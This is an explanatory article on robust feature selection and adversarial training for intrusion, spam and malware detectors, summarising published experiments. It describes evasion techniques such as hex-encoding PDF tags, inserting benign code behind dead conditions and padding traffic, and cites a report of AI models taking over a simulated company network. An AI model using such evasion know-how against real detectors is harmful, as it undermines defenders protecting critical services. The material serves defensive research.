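# Robust feature selection and robust training for machine learning in critical systems

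## What the two defences are and which attacks they answer

Robust feature selection and robust training prepare a machine-learning model for deliberate attacks before it is deployed. Both come from adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned models and defences against them. A *feature* is a measured property of an input, such as the time between two network packets, and *feature selection* means choosing which features the model will use. Ordinary selection favours features that help prediction, while robust selection also takes into account how hard each one would be for an attacker to exploit. *Robust training* is any training procedure designed to keep errors low when someone manipulates the inputs or the training data. In its main form, *adversarial training*, the model learns from copies of its training examples altered by simulated attacks.

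An application is critical when a wrong output can injure people or halt a service that others depend on. Regulators have their own definitions, which carry legal duties. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) cite doctored images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes, and stop signs that a vision model mistook for speed limit signs. But most of the evidence on the two defences comes from software that detects spam, malware and network intrusion. An intrusion detector can also be critical if it guards a hospital or a power company, but findings about it may not apply to a model that reads X-rays.

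### From traffic to an alarm

*Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) describes how network packets are converted into the numbers a model needs. A monitoring tool captures and timestamps each packet, then groups packets that have the same source and destination addresses, source and destination ports, and transport protocol. Each group is a *flow*, roughly one conversation between two machines. The tool closes the flow's record when the connection ends or after, say, 30 seconds without a packet. It then computes features from the packets in the record, such as duration, bytes per second and the average gap between packets. These features can be wrong even without an attack. For example, if the clock resolves only milliseconds, packets that arrive 100 microseconds apart can be recorded with a gap of zero.

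*Reliable Feature Selection for Adversarially Robust Cyber-Attack Detection* (Vitorino, Silva and colleagues, 2024) uses four datasets of recorded network flows, each with 83 features. Many of the features describe timing, with separate versions for the client, which opens the connection, and the server, which answers. The malicious packets in these datasets come from the client, so the attacker controls the client's timing directly but can affect the server's timing only by prompting it to respond.

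The simplest detector is linear. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

g(x) = w·x + b

Here x is the list of feature values, w the list of weights and b the constant. The detector raises an alarm when the score g(x) is zero or more. Suppose a detector has three features, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1: longest idle time (weight 2), average gap between the client's packets (weight 1) and average payload size (weight −2), with b = −1. A slow attack that holds connections open while sending very little might have the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Its score is 1.8 + 0.8 − 0.6 − 1 = 1.0, so it triggers the alarm. An ordinary download with the values 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8 scores −2.1 and passes. Vitorino and colleagues used ensembles of decision trees, which are not linear but also produce a score that is compared with a cut-off.

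A person or a machine then has to act on the alarm. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, studies a supercomputing centre in Illinois where a router automatically blocks the offending address for some alarms and a security team of nine handles the rest.

### Training as the reduction of a loss

The training algorithm learns the weights from examples with known labels, y = +1 for malicious and y = −1 for benign. It uses a *loss*, a number that grows as the score and label disagree more. A common choice is log(1 + e^(−y·g(x))). For the slow attack above, which has a score of 1, the loss is 0.31. A score of 3 would reduce it to 0.05, and a score of −1, a missed attack, would raise it to 1.31. The algorithm averages the loss over all the examples and adjusts w and b in small steps to lower the average.

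The weakness is that this average covers only the training examples. A large weight on idle time may work very well against last year's attacks but be nearly useless once attackers know to keep their connections busy.

### Choosing the features

Selection methods fall into three families. *Filter* methods rank features by a statistic of the data, such as how strongly each feature is associated with the label. They are fast because they take little or no account of the model that will use the features. *Wrapper* methods train the model on one candidate subset after another and keep the subset that performs best. They usually add features to an empty set or remove them from the full set, one at a time, and every trial requires another round of training. *Embedded* methods select features during training itself. The lasso, for instance, adds a penalty to the loss based on the size of the weights.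 This drives many weights to exactly zero, which removes their features from the model.

*SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 feature selection methods on 71 real datasets, and a simple filter, the F-test, gave the best balance across the criteria. Wrappers that search forwards or backwards through subsets of features were slow, performed poorly, and picked different features when the data changed slightly. This is close to the opposite of the usual textbook view that wrappers choose best because they test the model that will use the features. However, the benchmark gave each method one hour and substituted random features when time ran out, which hurts slow methods. It also did not test any method under attack.

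The second omission matters more. In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) knew of no way to estimate a model's resistance to attack without simulating attacks on that model, so they built their robust selection method as a wrapper. Robust selection, at least in their version, therefore belongs to the family of methods that did badly in the benchmark.

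Feature selection that ignores the attacker can make a model less secure. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model with fewer features may be easier to fool, because the attacker has fewer things to change. The procedure of Vitorino and colleagues, for example, does not account for the attacker. They ran five selection methods, including information gain, H(Y) − H(Y|X), which measures how much knowing the feature X reduces uncertainty about the label Y. They discarded every feature below 1% of total relevance and kept 26 of the 83 in CICIDS2017, a widely used collection of recorded attacks. The two top-ranked features were the maximum and mean idle time. Both are good predictors, but a client can shorten either by sending a packet during the pause.

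### Evasion and poisoning

An *evasion attack* changes an input to a finished model so that the model misclassifies it. For example, a spammer might write "che4p" for "cheap", or an intruder might pad packets to look like a download. A *poisoning attack* tampers with the training data, so that selection yields the wrong features or training yields the wrong model. For example, an attacker might slip crafted flows into the archived traffic that the operator will use to train the next version of an intrusion detector. Choosing features that are hard for an attacker to change and using adversarial training mainly defend against evasion. If someone has poisoned the data, the same steps can lead the operator to choose bad features with confidence.

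What an attacker can do depends heavily on how much he knows about the model. With full knowledge, which the literature calls *white-box* or perfect knowledge, he has the features, the weights and the training data, and can compute the smallest successful change. With partial knowledge he must approximate, for example by gathering similar data, training a substitute model, working out an attack on the substitute and trying it on the real target. In their spam experiments, Zhang and colleagues gave the simulated attacker 500 emails for this purpose and the real filter 2,500. In the *black-box* case, the attacker knows nothing about the inside of the model but can still send it inputs and watch the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries.

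Defenders still test against attackers with full knowledge of the system, because that is the worst case and because secrets leak. Real attackers often use much simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, made by cropping, masking or blurring images without any optimisation.

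Gradient-based attacks are harder to carry out on network traffic than on images. An image attacker can use the gradient of the model's score to work out how to change the pixels. An intrusion detector first converts packets into features, and the software that does this is usually not differentiable, so the attacker can't trace the gradient back to the packets, according to *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026). The same paper describes a method called PANDA that gets around this by converting packets into a greyscale image and back, which lets an attacker alter the image and recover valid packets from it.

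### Measuring a change

Calling a model robust requires specifying how large a change it can withstand. The *attack budget* is the largest total change the defender assumes an attacker can make to one input. There are four common ways to measure it. L0 counts the features that changed. L1 adds up the sizes of the changes. L2 is the straight-line distance between the old input and the new one, calculated as the square root of the sum of squared changes. L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single feature.

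Which attack counts as small depends on the measure used. Each of three changes can lower the slow attack's score from 1.0 to exactly zero, and the slightest further push then keeps the alarm from going off.

| Edit | New values (idle time, gap, payload) | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten idle time only | 0.40, 0.80, 0.30 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shortest straight line | 0.68, 0.69, 0.52 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
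| Equal shift in all three | 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

For a linear detector, these minimum changes follow from the weights. The smallest L1 change is the score divided by the largest absolute weight, or 1.0 / 2 = 0.5. The smallest L2 change is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, or 1.0 / 3 ≈ 0.33, and the new input is x − g(x)·w/‖w‖². The smallest L∞ change is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, or 1.0 / 5 = 0.2. Zhang and colleagues recommend L1 when it is easier for an attacker to change a few features a lot, and L2 when it is easier to change many features slightly. In a spam filter whose features record only whether a word is present, L0 and L1 both count the words that the spammer has to alter.

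None of the four measures how much effort a change takes the intruder. Shifting idle time by 0.2 may take no effort, but the same shift in payload size could ruin the attack.

### Judging a detector

The *detection rate*, also called recall or true positive rate, is the share of malicious inputs that the detector catches. The *false positive rate* is the share of benign inputs that it wrongly flags. Accuracy, the share of all inputs that it classifies correctly, can stay fairly high even when the detector misses almost every malicious input. When Vitorino and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained random forest that used only timing features, its detection rate fell from 88.59% to 0.01%, but its accuracy was still 74.48% because most of the test flows were benign.

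The detection rate and the false positive rate have to be read together. Raising the constant b lifts every score, so the detector catches more attacks but also flags more innocent traffic. It also becomes harder to evade. With b at −0.5, the slow attack scores 1.5, and the intruder has to cut idle time by 0.75 to get through, up from 0.5. A detector could therefore look robust just because it flags too much innocent traffic. To prevent this, researchers adjust each detector to the same low false positive rate before comparing detection rates. Zhang and colleagues use 1%, and note that such low rates are common in security work.

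The false-positive rate has to be low because attacks are rare. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a site that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which belong to intrusions. If a detector catches all 20 and also flags one benign record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% are. A 1% rate would produce some 10,000 false alarms a day alongside the 20 real ones. That rate is a convention for comparing detectors, and it is far too high for many live networks. *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) gives a similar calculation for a network with 50,000 flows an hour, where a 5.5% rate means about 2,750 false alerts every hour.

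Yang and colleagues counted between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day and could tie only 0.01% of them to successful attacks. The rest were not all mistakes, because 49% were correct matches on activity with a legitimate business reason and at least 27% came from failed attacks.

Overloaded analysts narrow the detection rules, which opens gaps. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) followed nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. An attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of the exclusions that named a file path just by choosing the right file name. Although these are written rules rather than learned models, the pressure on the analyst is the same. A defence that improves robustness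 but raises more false alarms may therefore lose that robustness when analysts add exclusions.

### How the defences differ, and the order of work

Feature selection limits which features an attacker can use. If the invented detector does not read idle time, changing idle time gains the intruder nothing, though he can still pad his payloads. Robust training keeps the feature but reduces its effect on the score. Suppose it halves the weight on idle time from 2 to 1. An attack that starts from the same score of 1.0 then has to cut idle time by 1.0, which is impossible from a value of 0.9 because idle time cannot fall below zero. Selection also discards information, while adversarial training takes more computation and, as Vassilev and colleagues note, usually reduces accuracy on unattacked inputs.

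Both defences should be applied before release, partly for practical reasons. The choice of features determines what the monitoring tools have to collect, and changing the features later means training and testing the model again. Outsiders can also probe the model once it is released. Repair is slow, partly because attacks take time to investigate. At the centre that Yang and colleagues studied, the investigation after a successful attack took 53 days on average.

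The team first writes a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. It also lists any conserved features, which the attacker cannot change on their own without breaking the attack. The team then selects features by how hard they would be for an attacker to exploit, decides how many to keep, and checks the data behind the choice for poisoning. Training follows feature selection because the simulated attacks have to act on the features that the finished model will use. The last step is an *adaptive attack*, in which someone with full knowledge of both defences tries to beat them. If the detection rate collapses at the agreed false positive rate, the team revises the features or the training, depending on which one the attack got through.

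## Recording what an attacker can change

A threat model should be specific enough that two people working from it would simulate the same attack. For the slow attack described earlier, it might begin with an intruder who wants to tie up a hospital's booking server by holding connections open without setting off the alarm. He knows which features the detector uses and has similar traffic to practise on, but he has not seen the weights or the training data. He controls a few client machines and nothing inside the hospital. The rest of the document records, for each feature, whether the intruder can change it, in which direction, with how much effort, and what else changes with it.

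### One row per feature

The entries below are for the slow attack only. A flood of traffic, or malware reporting to its owner, would need different ones.

| Feature | Can he change it? | Direction | Cost to him | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client packet timing | Yes | Shorter or longer | Shorter gaps need more packets; longer ones risk a time-out | Packet count, duration, rates |
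| Server packet timing | Only by prompting replies | Mostly shorter | Extra requests, with results that depend on the server's load | Server packet and byte counts |
| Client payload size | Yes | Up by padding; down only to what the request needs | Bandwidth, and a completed request may end the attack | Total bytes, bytes per second |
| Bytes per second | Not by itself | Follows bytes and duration | The cost of changing either | Nothing further |
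| Destination port | No, if the service uses one port | None | The attack misses its target | Not applicable |
| Opening TCP window (how much data the client says it will accept) | Yes, with his own packet software | Up or down | Some programming, once | Size and pace of the server's replies |

The last column is easy to get wrong. If the client sends six packets with gaps of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 24 seconds, the longest idle time is 24 seconds and the average gap is 8, ignoring the server's replies. If the intruder sends a filler packet halfway through the long pause, the longest idle time drops to 12 seconds, but the average gap also drops to 6.7 seconds and the packet count rises to seven. Spacing the original six packets more evenly, with gaps of 7, 7, 7, 7 and 12 seconds, also cuts the longest idle time to 12 seconds and keeps the average at 8, but the standard deviation of the gaps falls from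 8 seconds to 2. The intruder can therefore shorten the longest idle time without changing another feature if the detector uses only idle time, average gap and payload size, but not if it also uses the standard deviation of the gaps.

Other links between features are exact formulas. For instance, bytes per second is total bytes divided by duration. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) accounts for these formulas by sorting features into three groups. The simulated attacker edits a few features such as packet counts, the program recalculates the rates that depend on them, and all other features stay fixed.

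Researchers disagree about which features an attacker controls. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, assumed that an attacker controls what his own machine sends and when, but not how the victim responds or how the network software manages the connection. Under this assumption, the attacker could change 42 of 82 features, but not those describing the server's packets, the TCP flags (markers that open, close or manage a connection) or the opening window sizes. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) lets the attacker edit only five features directly, but two of them count the server's packets and bytes. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) treats flags sent by the source as directly controllable. It also has a middle category for statistics that an attacker can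 influence only by repeating his behaviour across many flows.

These choices can determine how robust a detector appears. Under a black-box attack with a large budget, Zaro's random forest still detected 99.8% of attack flows, while a small convolutional neural network detected 18.7%. The forest may have done better because it relies on server-side and flag features that the simulated attacker could not change, though Zaro did not test this. If so, the forest would be less robust than its score suggests against an intruder who sets flags with his own packet software.

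Cost is the hardest column to fill in. *CaFA* (2025), a system for attacking models that read tables of data, notes that researchers define cost in different ways, including as the money an attacker spends. Zaro's budgets at least translate into changes an engineer can judge. The limit for the main robustness score lets the attacker roughly double a typical feature's value, which Zaro considers plausible for someone who controls his own sending rate and packet sizes. Zaro used a larger limit, which allows a factor of about five, only as a stress test.

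Each cost also needs a date, because attackers' costs are falling. A December 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, put the median cost of an AI takeover of a hardened but undefended simulated company network at $168. The fall may be uneven, since GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and an older model 51% in the evasion tests in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

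The table looks quite different in other fields. A phisher builds the whole page and so controls most of the features that describe it, as *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) notes. With malware files, the direction of the change matters most. According to *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), an attacker can add useless sections or system calls to alter almost any feature measured without running the file. Removing content is riskier because the malware may need it, and monotonic classifiers exploit this by never lowering the suspicion score when features increase.

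### Feature values that match no real file or flow

Even a careful table of what an attacker can change may allow feature values that no real traffic could have. A *feature-space attack* edits feature values directly, without producing a working file or flow. A *realizable attack* changes the real object and keeps its malicious function working. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of real objects the *problem space* and explains why an attack that works on feature values may not correspond to any real object.

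Let z be a real object, such as a phone app, and φ the software that measures its features, so that x = φ(z). A feature-space attack finds a change δ that makes the detector accept x + δ. The attacker then needs a working app with exactly those feature values. He cannot run φ backwards to get one, because many apps can share the same values and some combinations of values belong to no app. Instead he applies a series of edits T to the original app and measures what comes out:

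φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

The extra term η stands for *side-effect features*, which the attacker changes unintentionally while changing others. For example, an attacker who adds a call to the Android system also has to supply valid parameters and import the code that the call depends on, which can alter other features. These changes may raise or lower the suspicion score.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four things to specify before simulating a realizable attack:

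- the edits available to the attacker
- the behaviour that has to survive them, with tests to check it
- the automatic clean-up that the edits have to withstand, such as removal of unused code
- what would look suspicious to a human analyst

The list also applies to network traffic. A filler packet in the slow attack must get past a firewall that drops malformed packets and must not cause the server to close the connection.

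They also prove that a realizable attack requires a successful feature-space attack within the limits that the real constraints impose. If the attacker also knows edits that can produce every feature change within those limits, he is certain to succeed. Someone attacking an image classifier can come close to this because he can set each pixel separately, but a malware author usually cannot. An exhaustive search that finds no feature-space attack is therefore reassuring for the defender, but only if the threat model allows everything the attacker can really do, so wrongly marking a feature as fixed is dangerous.

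Counting changed features can also make a detector look more robust than it is. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN, a linear detector of Android malware, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. They copied code from harmless apps into malware, behind a condition that is never true when the app runs. With full knowledge of both detectors, they produced an evasive version of every malicious app the detectors had caught, except those on which the code-analysis tool crashed. Evading Sec-SVM required adding more features, but each piece of copied code could add several at once, and most insertions took less than 100 seconds.

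Zaro checked how often simulated attacks on network data produce impossible records. Every clean test flow satisfied eight formulas that link the features. After the attacks, between 74% and 93% of altered flows violated at least one formula, depending on the attack and the budget. Zaro then repeated the attacks, recalculating the dependent features at every step, and the results changed little. The convolutional network's detection rate under the large-budget attack rose from 18.7% to 20.7%. The impossible records had therefore not distorted the result much in this case, although a record can satisfy all eight formulas and still match no possible sequence of packets.

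Few attack studies on tabular data cover all the constraints. The literature review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) counted 13 that respected structural rules, links between features and limits on which features can change. In 14 studies, the researchers wrote the constraints by hand from their knowledge of the field, much as in the table above.

### Evidence from PDF malware

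A study of PDF malware shows why recording what an attacker can change should come before training. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) used EvadeML to attack detectors that other researchers had published between 2012 and 2016. EvadeML rewrites actual PDFs by randomly inserting, deleting and swapping the objects inside. A sandbox, which is an isolated computer, opens each new version to check that it still behaves maliciously, and the detector scores it. EvadeML then keeps the most promising versions and alters them again, with 48 versions per generation and up to 20 generations.

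Two of the detectors, SL2013 and Hidost, classify a PDF by its structure. Each of their features records whether the file's object tree contains a particular path, such as the path to a script that runs when the file opens. PDFRate uses content and metadata, such as keyword counts and file size. Tong and colleagues tested PDFRate with its usual numerical features and with binarised features, which record only whether each value is zero.

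They retrained the detectors on two kinds of attack. One was EvadeML itself. The other was a feature-space attack that changed feature values to minimise

f(x) + λ‖x − x_M‖²

where f is the suspicion score, x_M the original malicious file's features and λ the price of a change. In both cases they attacked the detector, added the altered examples to its training data, retrained it and repeated the process. The table shows the share of 100 malicious test PDFs for which EvadeML failed to find an evasive version. In the last column, Tong and colleagues did not let the feature-space attack change conserved features, the ones that the malicious function needs.

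| Detector | No retraining | Feature-space attack | Real attack | Feature-space attack, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 96% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 98% | 100% |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2% | 100% | 96% | Not defined |
| PDFRate, binarised | 100% | 100% | Not needed | 100% |

EvadeML could still evade SL2013 and Hidost with about a third of the files after unrestricted feature-space training. For the numerical PDFRate, this training worked at least as well as training on the real attack, although the four-point difference amounts to four files. However, the retrained PDFRate caught noticeably less ordinary malware when the false positive rate had to stay below 1.5%. Tong and colleagues did not set the detectors to a common false positive rate, so some of the gains may come from detectors simply flagging more files.

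The binarised PDFRate resisted EvadeML without any retraining, which surprised the researchers. One likely reason is that an attacker gains nothing by raising a keyword count from 3 to 30 if the detector records only whether the count is zero. If so, the threat model should also include how the detector records each feature.

### Finding the conserved features

The unrestricted simulation allowed changes that no real attacker could make. It could disable the path to the malicious script and still label the file as malicious, so the detector learned from "malware" that contained no working attack. This may be why Hidost, after such training, also caught a much smaller share of ordinary malware at false positive rates below 1%.

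To find the features that a real attack needs, Tong and colleagues removed one object at a time from a malicious PDF and opened the rest in the sandbox. If the malicious behaviour stopped, they put an object from a harmless PDF in the removed object's place and tested again. They counted the path to the original object as conserved only if both deletion and replacement stopped the attack. Because PDFs attack in different ways and may need different paths, the researchers merged the conserved paths from many files, then dropped a path if the files that did not need it outnumbered those that did by at least three to one.

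This left 8 of SL2013's 6,087 features, 7 of Hidost's 961 and 4 of the binarised PDFRate's 135. Some of them, such as the path to a script, are obvious signs of danger, but others, such as the path to the list of pages, occur in practically every PDF.

Statistical selection misses many of these features because it favours whatever separates malicious files from harmless ones in the training data. A page list doesn't help separate them, even though the attack fails without it. A missing author name may separate them well, but only because malware writers don't bother to fill it in. When Tong and colleagues used an L1 penalty, as in the lasso, to reduce SL2013 to eight features, only three of the eight were conserved. To keep all the conserved features, they had to weaken the penalty until 510 features remained.

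Holding the conserved features fixed raised SL2013's robustness from 62% to 87% and Hidost's from 70% to 100%. Both detectors also did better on ordinary files than after unrestricted training. It is less clear how complete the list of conserved features must be. When Tong and colleagues fixed only the conserved features that involve JavaScript, as an expert might do by hand, SL2013 reached 100% but Hidost only 53%.

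Using only the conserved features is a poor alternative. A version of SL2013 that did so resisted EvadeML completely, but at a 4% false positive rate it missed 11% of ordinary malware. The equivalent version of PDFRate fell to 0% robustness against an attack that wrote tag names in hexadecimal code, so that "/JS" became "/#4a#53" and the extraction software no longer recognised it. The version that used all the features and was trained with the conserved ones fixed stayed at 98%. A feature is conserved only if the extraction software can recognise it in every form the attacker might use.

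Training on a real attack may protect only against that attack. Tong and colleagues also tried MalGAN, which uses a neural network to add features to malicious files. The detectors hardened against EvadeML mostly fell to 0%, while those trained with conserved features fixed stayed at 100%. MalGAN did not produce actual PDFs in these tests, but the researchers argue that its additions would be easy to make.

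Tong and colleagues defined conserved features only for yes-or-no features and left numerical ones to later work. Most flow features are numerical, so the practical equivalent in a threat model is a range of values. In the slow attack, the intruder can shorten the gaps between packets, but the attack loses its advantage if he sends too much. The team can find this limit by running the attack on a test network and changing one feature at a time.

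### When unrealistic attacks are good enough

Realizable attacks are slow to generate. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, timed AIMED, which edits Windows malware and tests each version in a sandbox, at 45 seconds per example. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard feature-space attack that follows the gradient of the loss, took 0.002 seconds. They therefore tested whether training on fast, unrealistic attacks protects a model against realistic ones. The table shows the share of realistically attacked examples that each model still classified correctly.

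| Task | Realistic attack | No hardening | Trained on cheap attack | Trained on realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (Neris data) | FENCE, edits features within network rules | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler, swaps in synonyms | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Windows malware | AIMED, edits the file | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training with the low-compute attack worked best when both attacks moved examples in the same direction. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It was between 0.88 and 0.97 on the botnet data, where both attacks made their largest change to the number of bytes sent from port 443. On malware it was 0.39. But a similar direction did not guarantee full protection. On the tweets the similarity was 0.92, yet training with the low-compute attack, which misspells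 words, gave only part of the protection. The researchers think this is because the misspelled examples were bunched together and missed many of the examples that synonym substitution can produce.

For malware, increasing the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000 did not change the result. Dyrmishi and colleagues also tried a feature-space attack in which every example obeyed their hand-written rules for the Windows file format, but the retrained detector scored 75.8%, slightly worse than with no hardening. They conclude that if unrealistic examples bring no improvement in a small trial, they will not bring any in a large one, so a team can run a small trial first.

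The 100% botnet result is less conclusive than it looks. Dyrmishi and colleagues knew of no attack that altered real botnet traffic, so their realistic attack also edited feature values. It kept those values consistent with one another, but the test didn't require anyone to send packets that would produce them.

Recent results on malware are closer to the unfavourable case. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, attacked a Windows malware detector with PGD and with MalGuise, which rewrites executable files without changing what they do. Undefended, the detector failed against every PGD attack and 13% of MalGuise attacks. Training against the matching attack cut these rates to as little as 3.2% for PGD and 5.1% for MalGuise, but training against one attack gave no protection against the other. The lack of protection against MalGuise is more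 serious in practice, because attackers have to submit working files.

Realistic training also depends on how complete the defender's list of modifications is. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained an Android malware detector on attacks that transplant code from harmless apps, and brought the success rates of two strong attacks below 17%. Training on the older of the two, which used the same pieces of code but searched less effectively, left the detector more than five times as vulnerable to the newer one. The protection also weakened as the attacker gained modifications that the defender had not trained on. The defender therefore has to add each new modification to the threat model and retrain the detector.

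## Selecting features by how hard they make evasion

Once the threat model records what an attacker can change, the team can use that record to choose features. Ordinary feature selection ignores this information, so it can score a habit that attackers could easily drop as highly as a trace that every attack must leave.

### Accurate features can be easy to fake

In *Robusta*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) compared several ways of choosing features for a spam filter, using SpamBase, a collection of about 5,000 emails described by word and character frequencies. They trained a small neural network on each set of features, then attacked each network with PGD, which could shift every feature by up to about 3% of its range.

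| Selection method | Features kept | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable selection | 22 | 91.7% | 18.1% |
| Information gain | 4 | 85.1% | 14.0% |
| Concrete autoencoder (a neural network that learns which features to keep) | 4 | 80.4% | 49.7% |
| Lasso | 4 | 80.1% | 55.4% |
| Robusta | 4 | 77.3% | 68.0% |

The ranking almost reverses under attack. Stable selection runs a method such as the lasso on many random samples of the data and keeps the features that the method picks consistently. This protects against chance variation in the samples, but not against an attacker who deliberately changes a feature. The stable set was also much larger than the others, which may partly explain why its performance fell so sharply.

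Ordinary feature selection can make a model easier or harder to attack, depending on the method. *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested four common methods with five types of classifier on a malware dataset with more than 260 features. Selecting features by information gain or by permutation importance (the drop in accuracy when one feature's values are shuffled) usually reduced the damage from attacks. Recursive elimination, which repeatedly retrains the model and drops the least important feature, often increased the damage when the attack altered the test inputs.

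But that attack added the same number to every feature of every input, which no malware author would do. The researchers also scored each method by how much it reduced the accuracy loss under attack. By that measure, a model that falls from 80% to 50% scores better than one that falls from 95% to 60%, although it is less accurate both before and after the attack.

### Accuracy plus hardness of evasion

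Zhang and colleagues put the attacker into the selection criterion itself. For a chosen number of features m, their method looks for the set θ that maximises

G(θ) + λS(θ)

G is the model's accuracy without attack. S is the *hardness of evasion*, the smallest change that gets a malicious input past the model, averaged over malicious inputs. The number λ sets how much S counts relative to G.

Trying every possible set would take far too long, so the method builds one up a feature at a time:

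1. Add one unused feature to the set chosen so far.
2. Train the model on this trial set and measure G on examples held back from training.
3. For each malicious example, search for the smallest change that makes the model accept it, and average these changes to get S.
4. Do the same for every other unused feature, then divide each S by the largest one found in this round.
5. Keep the feature with the highest G + λS, and start again until the set has m features.

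The method can also run backwards, starting with all the features and at each step removing the one whose absence leaves the highest score.

Suppose a team is choosing between two features for the slow-attack detector. Adding the client's longest idle time gives an accuracy of 0.97 and a hardness of 0.22, while adding the average gap between the server's packets gives 0.95 and 0.25. The server's gap has the higher hardness because the threat model treats the server's timing as fixed, so the simulated intruder has to change other features more. Based on accuracy alone, the team would choose idle time. With λ = 0.5, idle time scores 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.22/0.25 = 1.41 and the server's gap scores 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.45, so the team chooses the server's gap. With λ = 0.1, the scores are about 1.06 and 1.05, so the team chooses idle time.

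The division in step 4 gives λ a fairly concrete meaning. At λ = 0.5, a candidate whose hardness is 10% below the best in its round is penalized as much as it would be for a five-point drop in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues chose the highest λ that lowered the detection rate without attack by at most 1%, with the false positive rate held at 1%. For the spam filter, they tried 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and chose 0.5.

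The search in step 3 depends on the model. A linear model has an exact solution, given earlier. For a curved boundary, the search follows the gradient of the score until the model accepts the input, then moves the input as far back towards the malicious original as the model will still accept. The search can get stuck where the score is flat, so it runs twice, once from the malicious input and once from the nearest legitimate example, and keeps the result closer to the original. When features can take only whole-number values, the search changes one feature at a time, trying those with the steepest gradients first.

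### The spam and PDF experiments

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary wrapper that maximised G alone. Both experiments used a support vector machine (SVM), which places its boundary to leave a wide margin between the two classes. In the PDF experiment, the SVM had a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which lets the boundary curve.

| | Spam | PDF malware |
|---|---|---|
| Data | TREC 2007: 25,220 legitimate emails, 50,199 spam | 5,591 legitimate files, 5,993 malicious |
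| Features | 500 words, each present or absent | Counts of 114 keywords that label objects in the file |
| Model | Linear SVM | SVM with RBF kernel |
| Search | Adding features | Removing features |
| λ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Attacker's limit | 20 words added or disguised | 50 keywords added |
| Examples per run | 2,500 for training, 2,500 for testing | 500 for training, 500 for testing |
| Runs | 5 | 10 |

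The final test used a different attack from the selection step. When a spammer has only a substitute model, the real filter may still catch a message that barely fools the substitute, because the two models differ slightly. The test attacker therefore made each message look as legitimate as possible within a given budget. The researchers raised that budget step by step and recorded the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate.

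The spam experiments compared sets of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words. Without attack, the ordinary wrapper was occasionally slightly better, but not significantly so at the 95% level. Under attack, the robust method was significantly better in every comparison, whether the spammer had full or partial knowledge. It made evasion harder, but a spammer with a substitute model who knew which words the filter used could still get through almost every time by changing up to 20 words.

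The spam test may also understate what robust selection can do. To keep the computation manageable, the researchers first used information gain to cut more than 20,000 words to 500, so the robust method could choose only among words that an ordinary filter method had already selected.

The PDF results were less certain. The robust method had a higher average detection rate under attack, with no significant loss of accuracy without attack, but the results varied widely from run to run. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the small training sets and the curved boundary caused this variation. Against an attacker with full knowledge, only a few of the differences were significant. Against an attacker with partial knowledge, the robust method was significantly better for sets of 23, 46 and 68 keywords once the attacker could add more than three keywords. Zhang and colleagues report no such result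 for the largest set, which had 91 keywords.

### When the attacker can only add

In the PDF test, the simulated attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removing an object can break the file. Under this rule, the robust method mostly kept keywords that were more common in malicious files than in legitimate ones.

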